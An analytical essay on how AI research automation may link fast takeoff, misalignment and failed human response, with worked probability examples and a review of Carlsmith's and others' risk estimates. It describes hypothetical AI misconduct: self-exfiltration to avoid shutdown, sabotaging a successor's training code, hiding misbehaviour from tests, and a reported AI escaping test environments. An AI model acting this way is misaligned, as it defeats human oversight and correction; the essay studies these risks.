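# How automated AI research changes the joint probability of fast takeoff and misalignment

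## What it means to multiply the premises of an AI catastrophe

Many researchers who study AI safety worry most that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and permanently lose control of them. This has never happened, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past frequencies. Instead, they tend to break the event into premises that must all hold for the catastrophe to follow, assign a probability to each, and multiply these to get a stage-by-stage estimate. Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises in this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

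Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives too low a result, possibly by a lot, if one cause makes several premises more likely at once and the forecaster chose each number without considering the others. The automation of AI research by AI, which has advanced quickly since 2025, may be such a cause. Whether it links the premises, and how strongly, depends on exactly what the premises are.

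### The terms

Research automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do with little human work or checking. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models, describes an example. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

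Automation comes in degrees, and it can reach some parts of research long before others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The research group Epoch AI listed over sixty narrower tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Anthropic has since applied Epoch's scale to its own work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the company reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

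The code figure overstates automation in the strict sense, because someone still has to decide what the code is for, and Anthropic found in mid-2026 that Claude was much worse than people at choosing goals. The 26% figure is more accurate, but how accurate depends on how carefully the approving human checks the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the "leads" category doesn't require that person to understand the work.

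Fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI, which does research about as well as a good professional, to far superhuman AI, which outclasses every human expert at nearly everything, within months or about a year. Some forecasters think this is likely. In a 2023 model described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy gave 1 to 12 months as his best guess for how long the rise would take. He reasoned that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when the efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year.

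Older writing on the subject often used "fast takeoff" for a sudden jump and "slow takeoff" for a smooth curve. The definition here depends only on how long takeoff takes, so Davidson's smooth curve would still count as fast. *Astral Codex Ten* illustrates the point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep.

Misalignment means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, seriously enough to seek power against human wishes. An example would be an AI research assistant that secretly copies itself to outside servers so that nobody can switch it off. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that picks the wrong stock while trying to make money is incompetent, but its goal is fine. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong goal, like an employee who steals from the company. A chatbot that flatters its users may have something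 wrong with its goals, but it doesn't meet this definition because it is not seeking power.

Alignment verification means checking that a system's goals and behaviour are what its developers intended. Testers might, for instance, give a model an easy chance to cheat while leading it to think nobody is watching, then read its logs. But a system with bad goals may have reason to behave well when tested. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason safety research could be harder to speed up than capabilities research, since it is hard to tell whether safety is improving if systems hide misbehaviour.

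Failed response means that humans do not detect, stop or correct misaligned systems in time. A successful response could be as ordinary as a product recall. Humans might fail because they find the problem too late. For example, a company might discover that its model has been planting hidden flaws in the next model's training code only after the next model has taken over the running of its data centres. Carlsmith expects that some developers might also continue with systems they know to be unsafe, for profit or for fear of falling behind. He compares climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

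### Three premises and two ways to multiply them

These terms give a compact scenario with three premises:

- A: takeoff is fast.
- B: the most capable AI systems are misaligned.
- C: humans fail to respond in time.

Alignment verification is missing from the list because it affects two of the premises. Good checks during development let developers repair a system's goals, which makes B less likely. Good checks after release let developers catch a misaligned system in time to act, which makes C less likely.

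The scenario is also only one way a catastrophe could happen. Carlsmith thought that humans might fail to correct misaligned systems even if capabilities grew gradually, in which case B and C would hold without A. The probability that A, B and C all hold is therefore smaller than the total risk from AI, and a correction to it only partly carries over to the total.

A forecaster could assign B either of two probabilities. The marginal probability, P(B), is the chance of misalignment averaged over everything else that might be true, including every speed of takeoff. The conditional probability, P(B given A), is the chance of misalignment if takeoff is fast.

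Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can lie. Let the chance of fast takeoff be 25%. Let the chance of misalignment be 60% if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is not. The marginal probability of misalignment weights these two cases by how likely each is:

P(B) = 0.25 x 0.60 + 0.75 x 0.20 = 0.30

If the chance of fast takeoff is 25%, and the chance of misalignment given fast takeoff is 60%, then the chance of both is 0.25 x 0.60, or 15%. A forecaster may be right that the overall chance of misalignment is 30%, but multiplying 25% by that marginal figure would give 7.5%, half the correct joint probability.

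The general rule for three premises is the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) x P(B given A) x P(C given A and B)

It holds always, whatever the premises are and however they depend on one another. It also holds in any order, so a forecaster who finds it easier to start from misalignment can do so, provided that each later number assumes the earlier premises. The tempting shortcut drops the conditions:

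P(A) x P(B) x P(C)

Multiplying the premises' individual probabilities is guaranteed to give the true joint probability only if the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the odds on the rest.

The shortcut can be badly wrong, even in an everyday case. Suppose a traveller who must get home tonight holds tickets for two flights from the same airport, on different airlines. A storm comes on one evening in ten. Each airline has an 80% chance of cancelling its flight in a storm and a 2% chance on other evenings. Averaged over all evenings, each flight has a 9.8% chance of cancellation. Under the shortcut, the chance of losing both is 0.098 times 0.098, or just under 1%.

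If only the weather links the two airlines, the probability that both cancel is 0.1 x 0.8 x 0.8 for stormy evenings plus 0.9 x 0.02 x 0.02 for the rest, which comes to 6.4%. Neither cancellation causes the other, but the first is strong evidence of a storm, so a traveller who hears of it should raise their estimate of the chance of the second from 9.8% to about 66%.

The correction factor is the true joint probability divided by the product of the marginal probabilities. For the two flights, it is 0.064 divided by 0.0096, or about 6.7. A factor of 1 means the shortcut gives the right answer. The factor can fall below 1. If the airlines shared a single spare crew, a cancellation by one would free the crew for the other, and losing both flights would be rarer than the shortcut implies.

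For the AI scenario, the factor is the product of two ratios. The first, P(B given A) divided by P(B), is how much fast takeoff changes the probability of misalignment. The second, P(C given A and B) divided by P(C), is how much fast takeoff and misalignment together change the probability of a failed response. In the invented example, the first ratio is 2. If the second were 1.5, the shortcut would be too low by a factor of 3. If the second were one half, the two ratios would cancel and the shortcut would be correct only by coincidence.

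None of this shows that any published estimate is wrong. An estimate that multiplies true conditional probabilities already accounts for the dependence, and applying a correction factor would count it twice. Carlsmith states each of his premises as conditional on the ones before it, so on paper his calculation follows the chain rule. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine properly what they would believe if the earlier premises turned out true, and so the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". An estimate with correct arithmetic can therefore still understate the dependence, because probabilities labelled conditional may in effect be marginal.

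### The suspected shared driver

A shared driver is a single cause that changes the probability of several premises at once, as the storm did for the flights. Research automation may be one because it seems to affect both speed and supervision. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers in its report on a July 2025 workshop, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. As AI systems take over more of the research, humans understand and control less of it, and as progress speeds up, humans have less time to notice trouble and step in. According to the report, both effects get stronger as research becomes more automated. Faster progress is roughly premise A. Weaker understanding lets bad goals slip through, which bears on premise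 B. Weaker understanding also makes people slower to catch those goals, which bears on premise C, as does having less time.

A few years of airport records would show how far the correction factor for the flights is from 1. The factor for A, B and C can't be measured this way, because there are no records of past AI takeoffs.

Even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Workshop participants with strong views were split between expecting rapid progress toward high degrees of automation and expecting an early plateau, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will necessarily settle the disagreement. The effect on alignment is also unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that some people expect self-improving AI to produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind capabilities. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded that it does not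 yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI that is also aligned. Anthropic counts the effect on alignment among the things it is least certain about. It says that capable and well-aligned models might solve problems that people have been unable to solve, or that the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as each model builds the next.

Forecasters disagree about whether published estimates need correcting, and in which direction. Defenders of stage-by-stage estimates hold that a careful forecaster already conditions each premise on the earlier ones, which leaves little or nothing to correct. Critics reply that multiplying many hedged stages tends to give too low an answer on any subject. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Others make an argument specific to AI, that automated research makes fast takeoff and misalignment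 more likely to occur together, so the factor is above 1 for any forecaster who treats them separately. Still others argue that the same automation could also speed up alignment research and verification, in which case the link may be weak or even negative.

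## How much a shared cause can raise a joint probability

Whether or not published estimates need correcting, the probabilities of the separate premises limit how large the correction factor can be. The less likely each premise is on its own, the larger the factor can be.

### The ceiling on the factor

For any two premises,

P(A and B) = P(A) x P(B) + covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if the premises hold together more often than independence would imply, negative if they do so less often, and zero if they are independent. Dividing both sides by P(A) x P(B) gives the correction factor for the pair:

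correction factor = 1 + covariance / (P(A) x P(B)) = P(B given A) / P(B)

Suppose, for illustration, that fast takeoff and misalignment each have a marginal probability of 30%. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 9%. A link between them could raise it to at most 30%, because two things can't both happen more often than either one happens. It would reach 30% only if takeoff were fast in exactly the cases where the systems were misaligned. The link could therefore multiply the joint probability by at most 0.30 / 0.09, or about 3.3.

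Limits of this kind are called Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. The upper bound on a joint probability is the smallest of the marginal probabilities. For two premises, the joint probability can therefore exceed the product of the marginals by a factor of at most 1 divided by the larger marginal. A forecaster who thinks misalignment is 80% likely and ignores its link with takeoff speed can underestimate the joint probability by a factor of at most 1.25, however strong the link is. The lower bound for two premises is P(A) + P(B) - 1, or zero if that is negative. Two premises that are each 80% likely have at least a 60% chance of both being true, while for two at 30% the lower bound is zero.

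The more premises there are, the more the product of their probabilities can understate their joint probability. Adding the premise that the response fails, with an invented marginal of 50%, cuts the product to 4.5% but leaves the upper bound at 30%, so the joint probability could be up to 6.7 times the product. Ten premises at 80% each multiply to about 11%, but their joint probability is 80% if they all hold in the same cases.

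The gap between the product and the ceiling mattered a great deal in the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had pooled risky loans and sold claims on the pool in order of priority, so that holders of the senior claims lost money only after everyone else had. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the scheme with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim that fails only if both bonds do. If the defaults are uncorrelated, the senior claim fails 1% of the time. Adding a third such bond, with a senior claim that fails only if all three default, lowers this to 0.1%. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, the senior claim in either case fails 10% of the time, as often as a single bond.

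Rating agencies had built their expertise by judging companies one at a time, but rating the new products also required knowing whether defaults would happen together. About 60% of these products were rated AAA, the top rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA claims of one type in 2007, and the agencies later cut 27 of them to "junk". Coval and colleagues blame small errors in the estimated default rates as well as errors in the correlations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring a shared cause. But it shows that experience with single probabilities doesn't always carry over to joint ones.

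Correlation is a common way to describe a link that is weaker than perfect. It is the covariance rescaled so that it can't exceed 1. For two events with the same probability p,

correlation = (P(A and B) - p²) / (p x (1 - p))

If fast takeoff and misalignment each have a probability of 30% and the correlation between them is 0.3, their joint probability is 0.09 + 0.3 x 0.21, or 15.3%. This is 1.7 times the 9% it would be if they were independent.

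A correlation of 0.3 is a substantial claim. When two events are equally likely, their correlation equals the probability of one if the other happens minus its probability if the other does not. In this example, misalignment has a 51% chance if takeoff is fast and a 21% chance if it is not, a gap of 30 percentage points.

Correlations are harder to interpret when the two premises have different probabilities. If the probabilities are 10% and 50%, for example, the correlation cannot exceed 0.33. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating the two conditional probabilities instead, which are also easier to argue about.

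### A driver with two states

A correlation between the premises doesn't explain why they are linked. Research automation could explain it by affecting both, as the storm grounded both flights. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that automation will turn out either high or low, with a 50% chance of each, and that it affects the premises as follows.

| Premise | If automation is high | If automation is low | Marginal probability |
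|---|---|---|---|
| A: takeoff is fast | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| B: the systems are misaligned | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| C: humans fail to respond | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose also that automation is the only link between the premises. Each joint probability is then an average over the two states, as it was for the flights:

P(A and B) = 0.5 x (0.5 x 0.4) + 0.5 x (0.1 x 0.2) = 0.11

P(A and B and C) = 0.5 x (0.5 x 0.4 x 0.7) + 0.5 x (0.1 x 0.2 x 0.3) = 0.073

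Multiplying the marginals would give 0.09 and 0.045. The factor is 1.2 for the pair and 1.6 for all three.

Adding the third premise, a failed response, increases the factor because the first two premises are evidence about the shared cause, the level of automation. Suppose a forecaster gives high automation a 50% chance. Learning that takeoff is fast should raise this to 83%, because fast takeoff is five times as likely when automation is high. The chance of misalignment then rises from 30% to about 37%, a factor of 1.22. Learning that the systems are also misaligned should raise the chance of high automation to 91%, and the chance of a failed response then rises from 50% to 66%, a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the two factors makes the joint probability about 1.6 times the product of the three separate probabilities.

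A stronger driver gives a larger factor. Suppose fast takeoff and misalignment each have a 55% chance if automation is high and a 5% chance if it is low, and the response has an 80% chance of failing if automation is high and a 20% chance if it is low. The marginals are the same as before, but all three premises hold together 12.1% of the time, 2.7 times as often as if they were independent. That takes a very powerful driver, one that makes fast takeoff and misalignment each eleven times as likely when automation is high as when it is low.

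For a driver with two states, the covariance of A and B has a simple form:

covariance = P(high) x P(low) x (change in A) x (change in B)

Here "change" means the premise's probability under high automation minus its probability under low automation. In the first example, this gives 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.4 x 0.2 = 0.02, which is the difference between 0.11 and 0.09.

A shared driver's effects on the probabilities of the two premises multiply, so a driver that affects only one premise creates no link between them, however large that effect is. Evidence that automation speeds up AI progress therefore can't justify a correction without evidence that automation also affects misalignment or the human response.

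The covariance can also be negative, if automation makes fast takeoff more likely but misalignment less likely, perhaps by speeding up the work of checking AI systems. Swapping the two figures for misalignment, to 20% under high automation and 40% under low automation, lowers P(A and B) to 7% and the factor to 0.8. The factor for all three premises is 0.9, which is closer to 1 because high automation still makes a failed response more likely, partly offsetting its effect on misalignment.

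The following table compares these cases. The marginals are 30%, 30% and 50% in every row.

| Link between the premises | A and B | Factor | A, B and C | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Moderate driver | 11% | 1.2 | 7.3% | 1.6 |
| Strong driver | 15.3% | 1.7 | 12.1% | 2.7 |
| Driver that lowers misalignment | 7% | 0.8 | 4.1% | 0.9 |
| Strongest possible link | 30% | 3.3 | 30% | 6.7 |

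The formula also contains P(high) x P(low), which is zero when the forecaster is certain about the driver. Suppose the chance of high automation in the moderate case is 90% instead of 50%. The marginals rise to 46%, 38% and 66%, and their product is 11.5%. The true joint probability is 12.7%, up from 7.3%, so the factor is only 1.1. Multiplying the marginals now gives nearly the right answer because a forecaster who is confident of high automation has already included its effects in each marginal.

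At a 10% chance of high automation, the factor is 1.9, though the joint probability is only 1.9%. The correction therefore matters less to someone convinced that high automation is coming than to someone who is unsure. Participants in the 2025 workshop who disagreed about how far automation will go might need different corrections, even if they agreed on its effects.

Besides sharing a cause with a failed response, fast takeoff could itself make one more likely by leaving people less time. In the moderate case, suppose that under high automation the chance of a failed response is 80% if takeoff is fast and 60% if it is slow. The average is still 70% and every marginal is unchanged, but the joint probability rises from 7.3% to 8.3%, and the factor rises from 1.6 to 1.8.

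### Why rare events give large factors

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A plant with two cooling pumps loses its cooling only if both fail, but a flood or a faulty maintenance procedure could disable both at once. Safety engineers, including those who assess nuclear plants, call this a common-cause failure. A simple model uses the beta factor, the share of each component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group.

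According to Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Its generic values are about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher if the components share their environment, design or maintenance.

If each of two components fails with probability p, the usual approximation is

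P(both fail) = beta x p + ((1 - beta) x p)²

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Dividing by p² gives the correction factor:

correction factor = beta / p + (1 - beta)²

Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time, with a beta of 10%. The common cause makes both fail 0.1% of the time, and independent failures coincide another 0.0081% of the time, for a total of about 0.108%. Multiplying the marginals gives 0.01%, so the correction factor is about 11. Nearly all of the joint risk comes from the common cause, although it accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures.

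With the same beta, two events that each have a probability of 30% need a correction of only about 1.14. Coincidence alone makes them happen together often, so the common cause adds relatively little. (The approximation suits rare events. An exact calculation for the 30% events gives 1.17.)

The factor also grows as the events become less likely if the correlation is held fixed. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.2 for two events that each have a 60% probability, 1.7 at 30%, 3.7 at 10% and about 31 at 1%. The effect of a given correlation therefore depends on the marginal probabilities.

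So assuming independence causes the largest proportional error for forecasters who give low probabilities. With a beta of 10%, someone who puts fast takeoff and misalignment at 2% each would need to multiply the joint probability by almost 6, while for someone who puts both at 30% the factor is close to 1. The absolute error is larger for the second forecaster, whose joint probability rises by more than a percentage point. The first forecaster's rises from 0.04% to 0.23%, less than a fifth of a point. Quoting only the factor would make the first forecaster's error look more consequential than it may be.

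A common cause also limits how far extra premises can lower an estimate. If the plant adds a third pump with the same 1% failure rate, independence would imply that all three fail once in a million demands. With a beta of 10%, they fail together about once in a thousand. That is only slightly less often than two pumps do, because the common cause disables the third pump too. Similarly, dividing an AI catastrophe into more steps makes the product smaller, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely if one cause could produce every step.

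Forecasters can't work out the joint probability of more than two premises just by estimating the link between each pair. Lagos and Ávila adjusted six models of simultaneous failure so that they matched for every pair of components, then compared them on systems of 30 components. With a pairwise beta of 20%, the average number of components that failed in the first failure event ranged from 1.24 to 6 across the models. With a pairwise beta of 50%, it ranged from about 2 to 15.

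Three events can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, two fair coin tosses can produce three such events: heads on the first toss, heads on the second, and both tosses landing the same way. Each has a probability of one half, and any two are independent. But if the first two happen, the third must too, so all three occur a quarter of the time, twice the one eighth obtained by multiplying their probabilities. For the AI scenario, a forecaster therefore has to estimate P(C given A and B) directly.

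### The fast scenario and total risk

Doubling the probability of a fast takeoff with misalignment does not double the total risk from AI, because a catastrophe could also follow a slow takeoff. A stronger link between speed and misalignment also makes misalignment in a slow takeoff less likely.

Let fast takeoff and misalignment again have marginals of 30% each. Suppose misaligned systems cause a catastrophe 90% of the time if takeoff is fast and 50% of the time if it is slow, when people have longer to respond. Leave aside catastrophes that don't involve misalignment. These numbers are invented too. If speed and misalignment are independent, then

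fast-scenario risk = 0.09 x 0.9 = 8.1%

slow-scenario risk = 0.21 x 0.5 = 10.5%

total risk = 18.6%

Now let a shared driver raise P(A and B) from 9% to 15% without changing either marginal:

fast-scenario risk = 0.15 x 0.9 = 13.5%

slow-scenario risk = 0.15 x 0.5 = 7.5%

total risk = 21%

The risk from the fast scenario has risen by two thirds, but the total risk by only about an eighth. Misalignment still has an overall probability of 30%, so the 6 percentage points that joined fast takeoff had to come from slow takeoff. Misaligned systems are 40 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, so this shift raises the total by 0.06 x 0.4, or 2.4 points. Even at the Fréchet bound, with all misalignment occurring in fast takeoffs, the total would be 27%. If misaligned systems were equally dangerous at either speed, the link would not change the total.

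Suppose instead that research automation raises the marginal probability of misalignment from 30% to 40%, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Speed and misalignment are still independent, so the correction factor is still 1, but total risk rises from 18.6% to 24.8%. This increase of 6.2 points is more than twice the increase produced by the link between speed and misalignment. An argument that automation makes misalignment more likely may therefore matter more for total risk than an argument that misalignment and fast takeoff tend to occur together, although only the second is a reason to correct the product of the two probabilities.

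A forecaster who strengthens the link between fast takeoff and misalignment can easily raise the marginal probability of misalignment as well without noticing. For example, a forecaster who becomes convinced that a fast takeoff makes misalignment more likely might raise its probability in a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% and leave it at 30% in a slow takeoff. Total risk would then rise by 5.4 points to 24%. The link accounts for 2.4 of those points, and the other 3 come from the increase in the marginal probability from 30% to 36%. To change only the link, the forecaster would have to lower the probability of misalignment in a slow takeoff to about 21%.

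The right revision depends on what the original 30% meant. If it was a marginal probability, averaged over fast and slow takeoffs, then raising the figure for one requires lowering the figure for the other. If the forecaster arrived at 30% by picturing gradual progress, it was already an estimate for slow takeoff, and that figure should stay where it is. Published estimates often don't make clear which was meant, and the two readings can give noticeably different totals from the same new argument.

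Total risk also includes catastrophes that don't involve misalignment, such as those people cause by misusing AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that blocking a step on one path can reduce the risk from that path, but that a claim about overall risk must also consider alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. The same holds when new evidence makes one path look more dangerous, because some of the probability added to that path may have come from another that was nearly as bad.

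### All of them, or at least one

Positive dependence makes it more likely that all of several events happen. It also makes it less likely that at least one does. For two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A and B)

If the probability of each event is fixed, every percentage point that a link adds to the probability of both happening is subtracted from the probability that at least one happens. In an example from Coval and colleagues, two uncorrelated bonds with a 10% default rate have a 19% chance that at least one defaults. If they always default together, the chance is 10%. Correlation therefore lowers the risk to the junior claim, which loses money if either bond defaults, while raising the risk to the senior claim, which loses money only if both do.

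People who argue that AI is dangerous sometimes list many separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki name four, without assigning probabilities: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. If each had, for illustration, a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 34%. If a single shared condition fully determined all four, the chance would be 10%, and adding more routes determined by that condition would not raise it.

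A more moderate link makes less difference. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of being badly prepared for advanced AI, in which case each of the four routes has an 18% chance of leading to disaster, and a 50% chance of being well prepared, in which case each has a 2% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is 31%, compared with 34% if the routes were independent. The chance that all four occur rises about fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05%. A shared cause can therefore greatly change the probability that every premise in an argument holds, yet barely change the probability that at least one of several routes leads to disaster.

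The list may also need no adjustment for dependence. If each 10% is the probability that a particular route is the first to lead to the catastrophe, the routes are mutually exclusive and the probabilities add to 40%. As with the forecaster's 30%, the right calculation depends on what the numbers were meant to measure.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, its goals do not threaten humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one layer works, so destruction requires all four to fail. A shared cause of failure makes destruction more likely because it can make several layers fail together.

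Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four layers fail 6% of the time. Now suppose that institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that each layer fails 80% of the time if they are weak and 20% if they are strong. Each layer still fails 50% of the time on average, but all four now fail 21% of the time. At the Fréchet bound, all four would fail 50% of the time, so four layers would protect no better than one.

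Cappelen and colleagues recognise that the chance of survival depends on whether the layers fail independently. They use the chain rule, estimating how likely each layer is to work assuming the earlier ones have failed. They also argue that each layer faces its own challenges, which are structurally independent of those facing the others. But layers with different challenges can still depend on the same people to meet them. A world too disorganised to agree on a ban might also be too disorganised to monitor its AI systems.

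Grossi's commentary on their model, *What are the odds?* (2025), argues that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should put the chance of destruction higher than it first appears, given the structural relationships between the layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines the same problem within one layer. It compares seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how far the failures overlap, and notes that combining techniques with identical failure modes would add no protection.

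A pessimist who says that survival needs many things to go right is also multiplying probabilities, but to get the chance of survival. Suppose five things must go right and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 3%. If all five depend on the weak or strong institutions of the previous example, so that each goes right 20% of the time in the weak case and 80% in the strong case, the chance is 16%. Ignoring this shared cause would make the estimated chance of destruction too high, at 97% instead of 84%, whereas in the four-layer example it made the estimate too low.

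## The case for trusting stage-by-stage estimates

Defenders of stage-by-stage estimates accept that a shared cause can raise a joint probability, but argue that correctly conditioned estimates already include its effect. In the earlier example of a moderate driver, a forecaster who conditions each premise on the ones before it gets the true joint probability, 7.3%, without mentioning automation or estimating a correlation.

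Multiplying stage-by-stage estimates works even when the stages depend heavily on one another, as long as each estimate is conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets, all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing ten blue sweets in a row is one third, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. So multiplying ten conditional probabilities doesn't have to give a tiny number. If the answer is too low, at least one of the probabilities must be too low, and a critic ought to be able to say which.

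### Six premises and a 5% estimate

Carlsmith built his 2021 estimate stage by stage, judging how likely each of six premises was to hold by 2070 if all the earlier ones did. The estimate concerns AI systems, called "advanced agents" here, that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

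| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Building advanced agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some agents in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
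| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every premise.

His explanations suggest that he did condition each probability on the earlier premises. He wrote that premise 4 is much more likely if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people are then probably building agents that are both misaligned and tempting to use. He also tried a shorter version without the premise about incentives. Its probabilities were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 35% is for premise 3, and is lower than the original 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives.

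Together, these figures imply that premise 3 has only a 15% chance of being true without strong incentives, since 0.8 x 0.40 + 0.2 x 0.15 = 0.35. The 40% therefore already reflects the link between incentives and alignment.

Carlsmith wrote the shorter version partly to check whether his answer depended on the number of premises. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Getting 5% both ways is only mildly reassuring, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make the versions agree. He put little weight on the exact figure. Low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind.

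By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. In a 2023 essay, he explained why 5% now seemed too low. Dividing it by the 65% chance that advanced agents become possible gives about 8%, which implied that he would be 92% confident of humanity avoiding this catastrophe once such machines existed. He didn't expect to feel that confident when facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion.

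The revision partly supports the method. Because he had stated the 65% separately, he could divide it out and see what his other estimates implied, which nobody can do with a bare 5%. But it also shows that a careful forecaster can label every number as conditional, multiply correctly, and still arrive at half the probability he will give a year later.

The essay includes a check that might have caught this earlier. A consistent forecaster should never think their estimate is more than 50% likely to double later. Someone who estimates 5% but expects to end up above 10% should therefore raise the estimate now.

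The 65% estimate for premise 1 is now out of date. It left about a one-in-three chance that nobody would be able to build advanced agents by 2070. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a blogger named Liam describes a year in which AI agents became far more capable and AI produced breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science. AI systems also broke out of their test environments, and some of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a 75% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045. That is arguably a harder test than premise 1, and its deadline is 25 years earlier.

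Setting premise 1 to 100% and keeping the other numbers the same raises the 2021 estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Premise 2 is also hard to doubt now that the leading AI companies are competing to build agents, and setting both premises to 100% raises the estimate to 9.9%.

Even this update may be too small. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. That 40% was an average over all the dates before 2070 when advanced agents might arrive. If they arrive decades early, researchers lose most of that time, and 40% is no longer the right conditional probability.

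### Where takeoff speed enters

None of the six premises mentions takeoff speed, because Carlsmith thinks AI could be seriously dangerous even if progress is gradual.

Takeoff speed still affects his numbers. He gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false partly because he expects "warning shots", cases where weaker systems misbehave and people notice and correct them. If capable systems follow soon after the first warning, people have less time to learn from it. For premise 5, he doubts that a trillion dollars of damage would inevitably lead to humans losing all power, especially if takeoff is slow.

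He also describes rapid progress, perhaps because AI development is increasingly automated, as a key way human correction could fail. People would have less experience with misaligned systems and would be coping with more upheaval. A lead of a few months would also give a developer or an AI system a larger advantage over its rivals.

The 40% for premise 5 must therefore be an average over different speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff has a 25% chance of being fast, and that premise 5 has a 70% chance in a fast takeoff and a 30% chance in a slow one:

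0.25 x 0.70 + 0.75 x 0.30 = 0.40

Averaging premise 5 over fast and slow takeoff gives the same answer as splitting it into two cases, though splitting it would make the reasoning easier to follow.

The average is right only if the 25% is the chance of fast takeoff given premises 1 to 4, which could well differ from the overall chance. If AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, progress may have outrun people's ability to respond. If the chance of fast takeoff in that situation were 50%, premise 5 would rise to 50% and the 2021 estimate would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. Carlsmith called the plausibility of such rapid progress "a very open question" and didn't give a probability for it, so readers can't check which weight he had in mind.

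### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

In 2025, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a lower estimate in response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The estimate has five stages:

- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Current training methods leave them catastrophically misaligned (30%).
- More sophisticated alignment methods also fail (30%).
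- People don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40%).
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

0.9 x 0.3 x 0.3 x 0.4 x 0.8 = 2.6%

This covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 8% to other ways that AI could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The post states that each number is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The 80%, for example, applies to a world where people have built superintelligence, have failed to align it and have had no near miss alarming enough to make them stop. If all five numbers were chosen that way, they need no correction.

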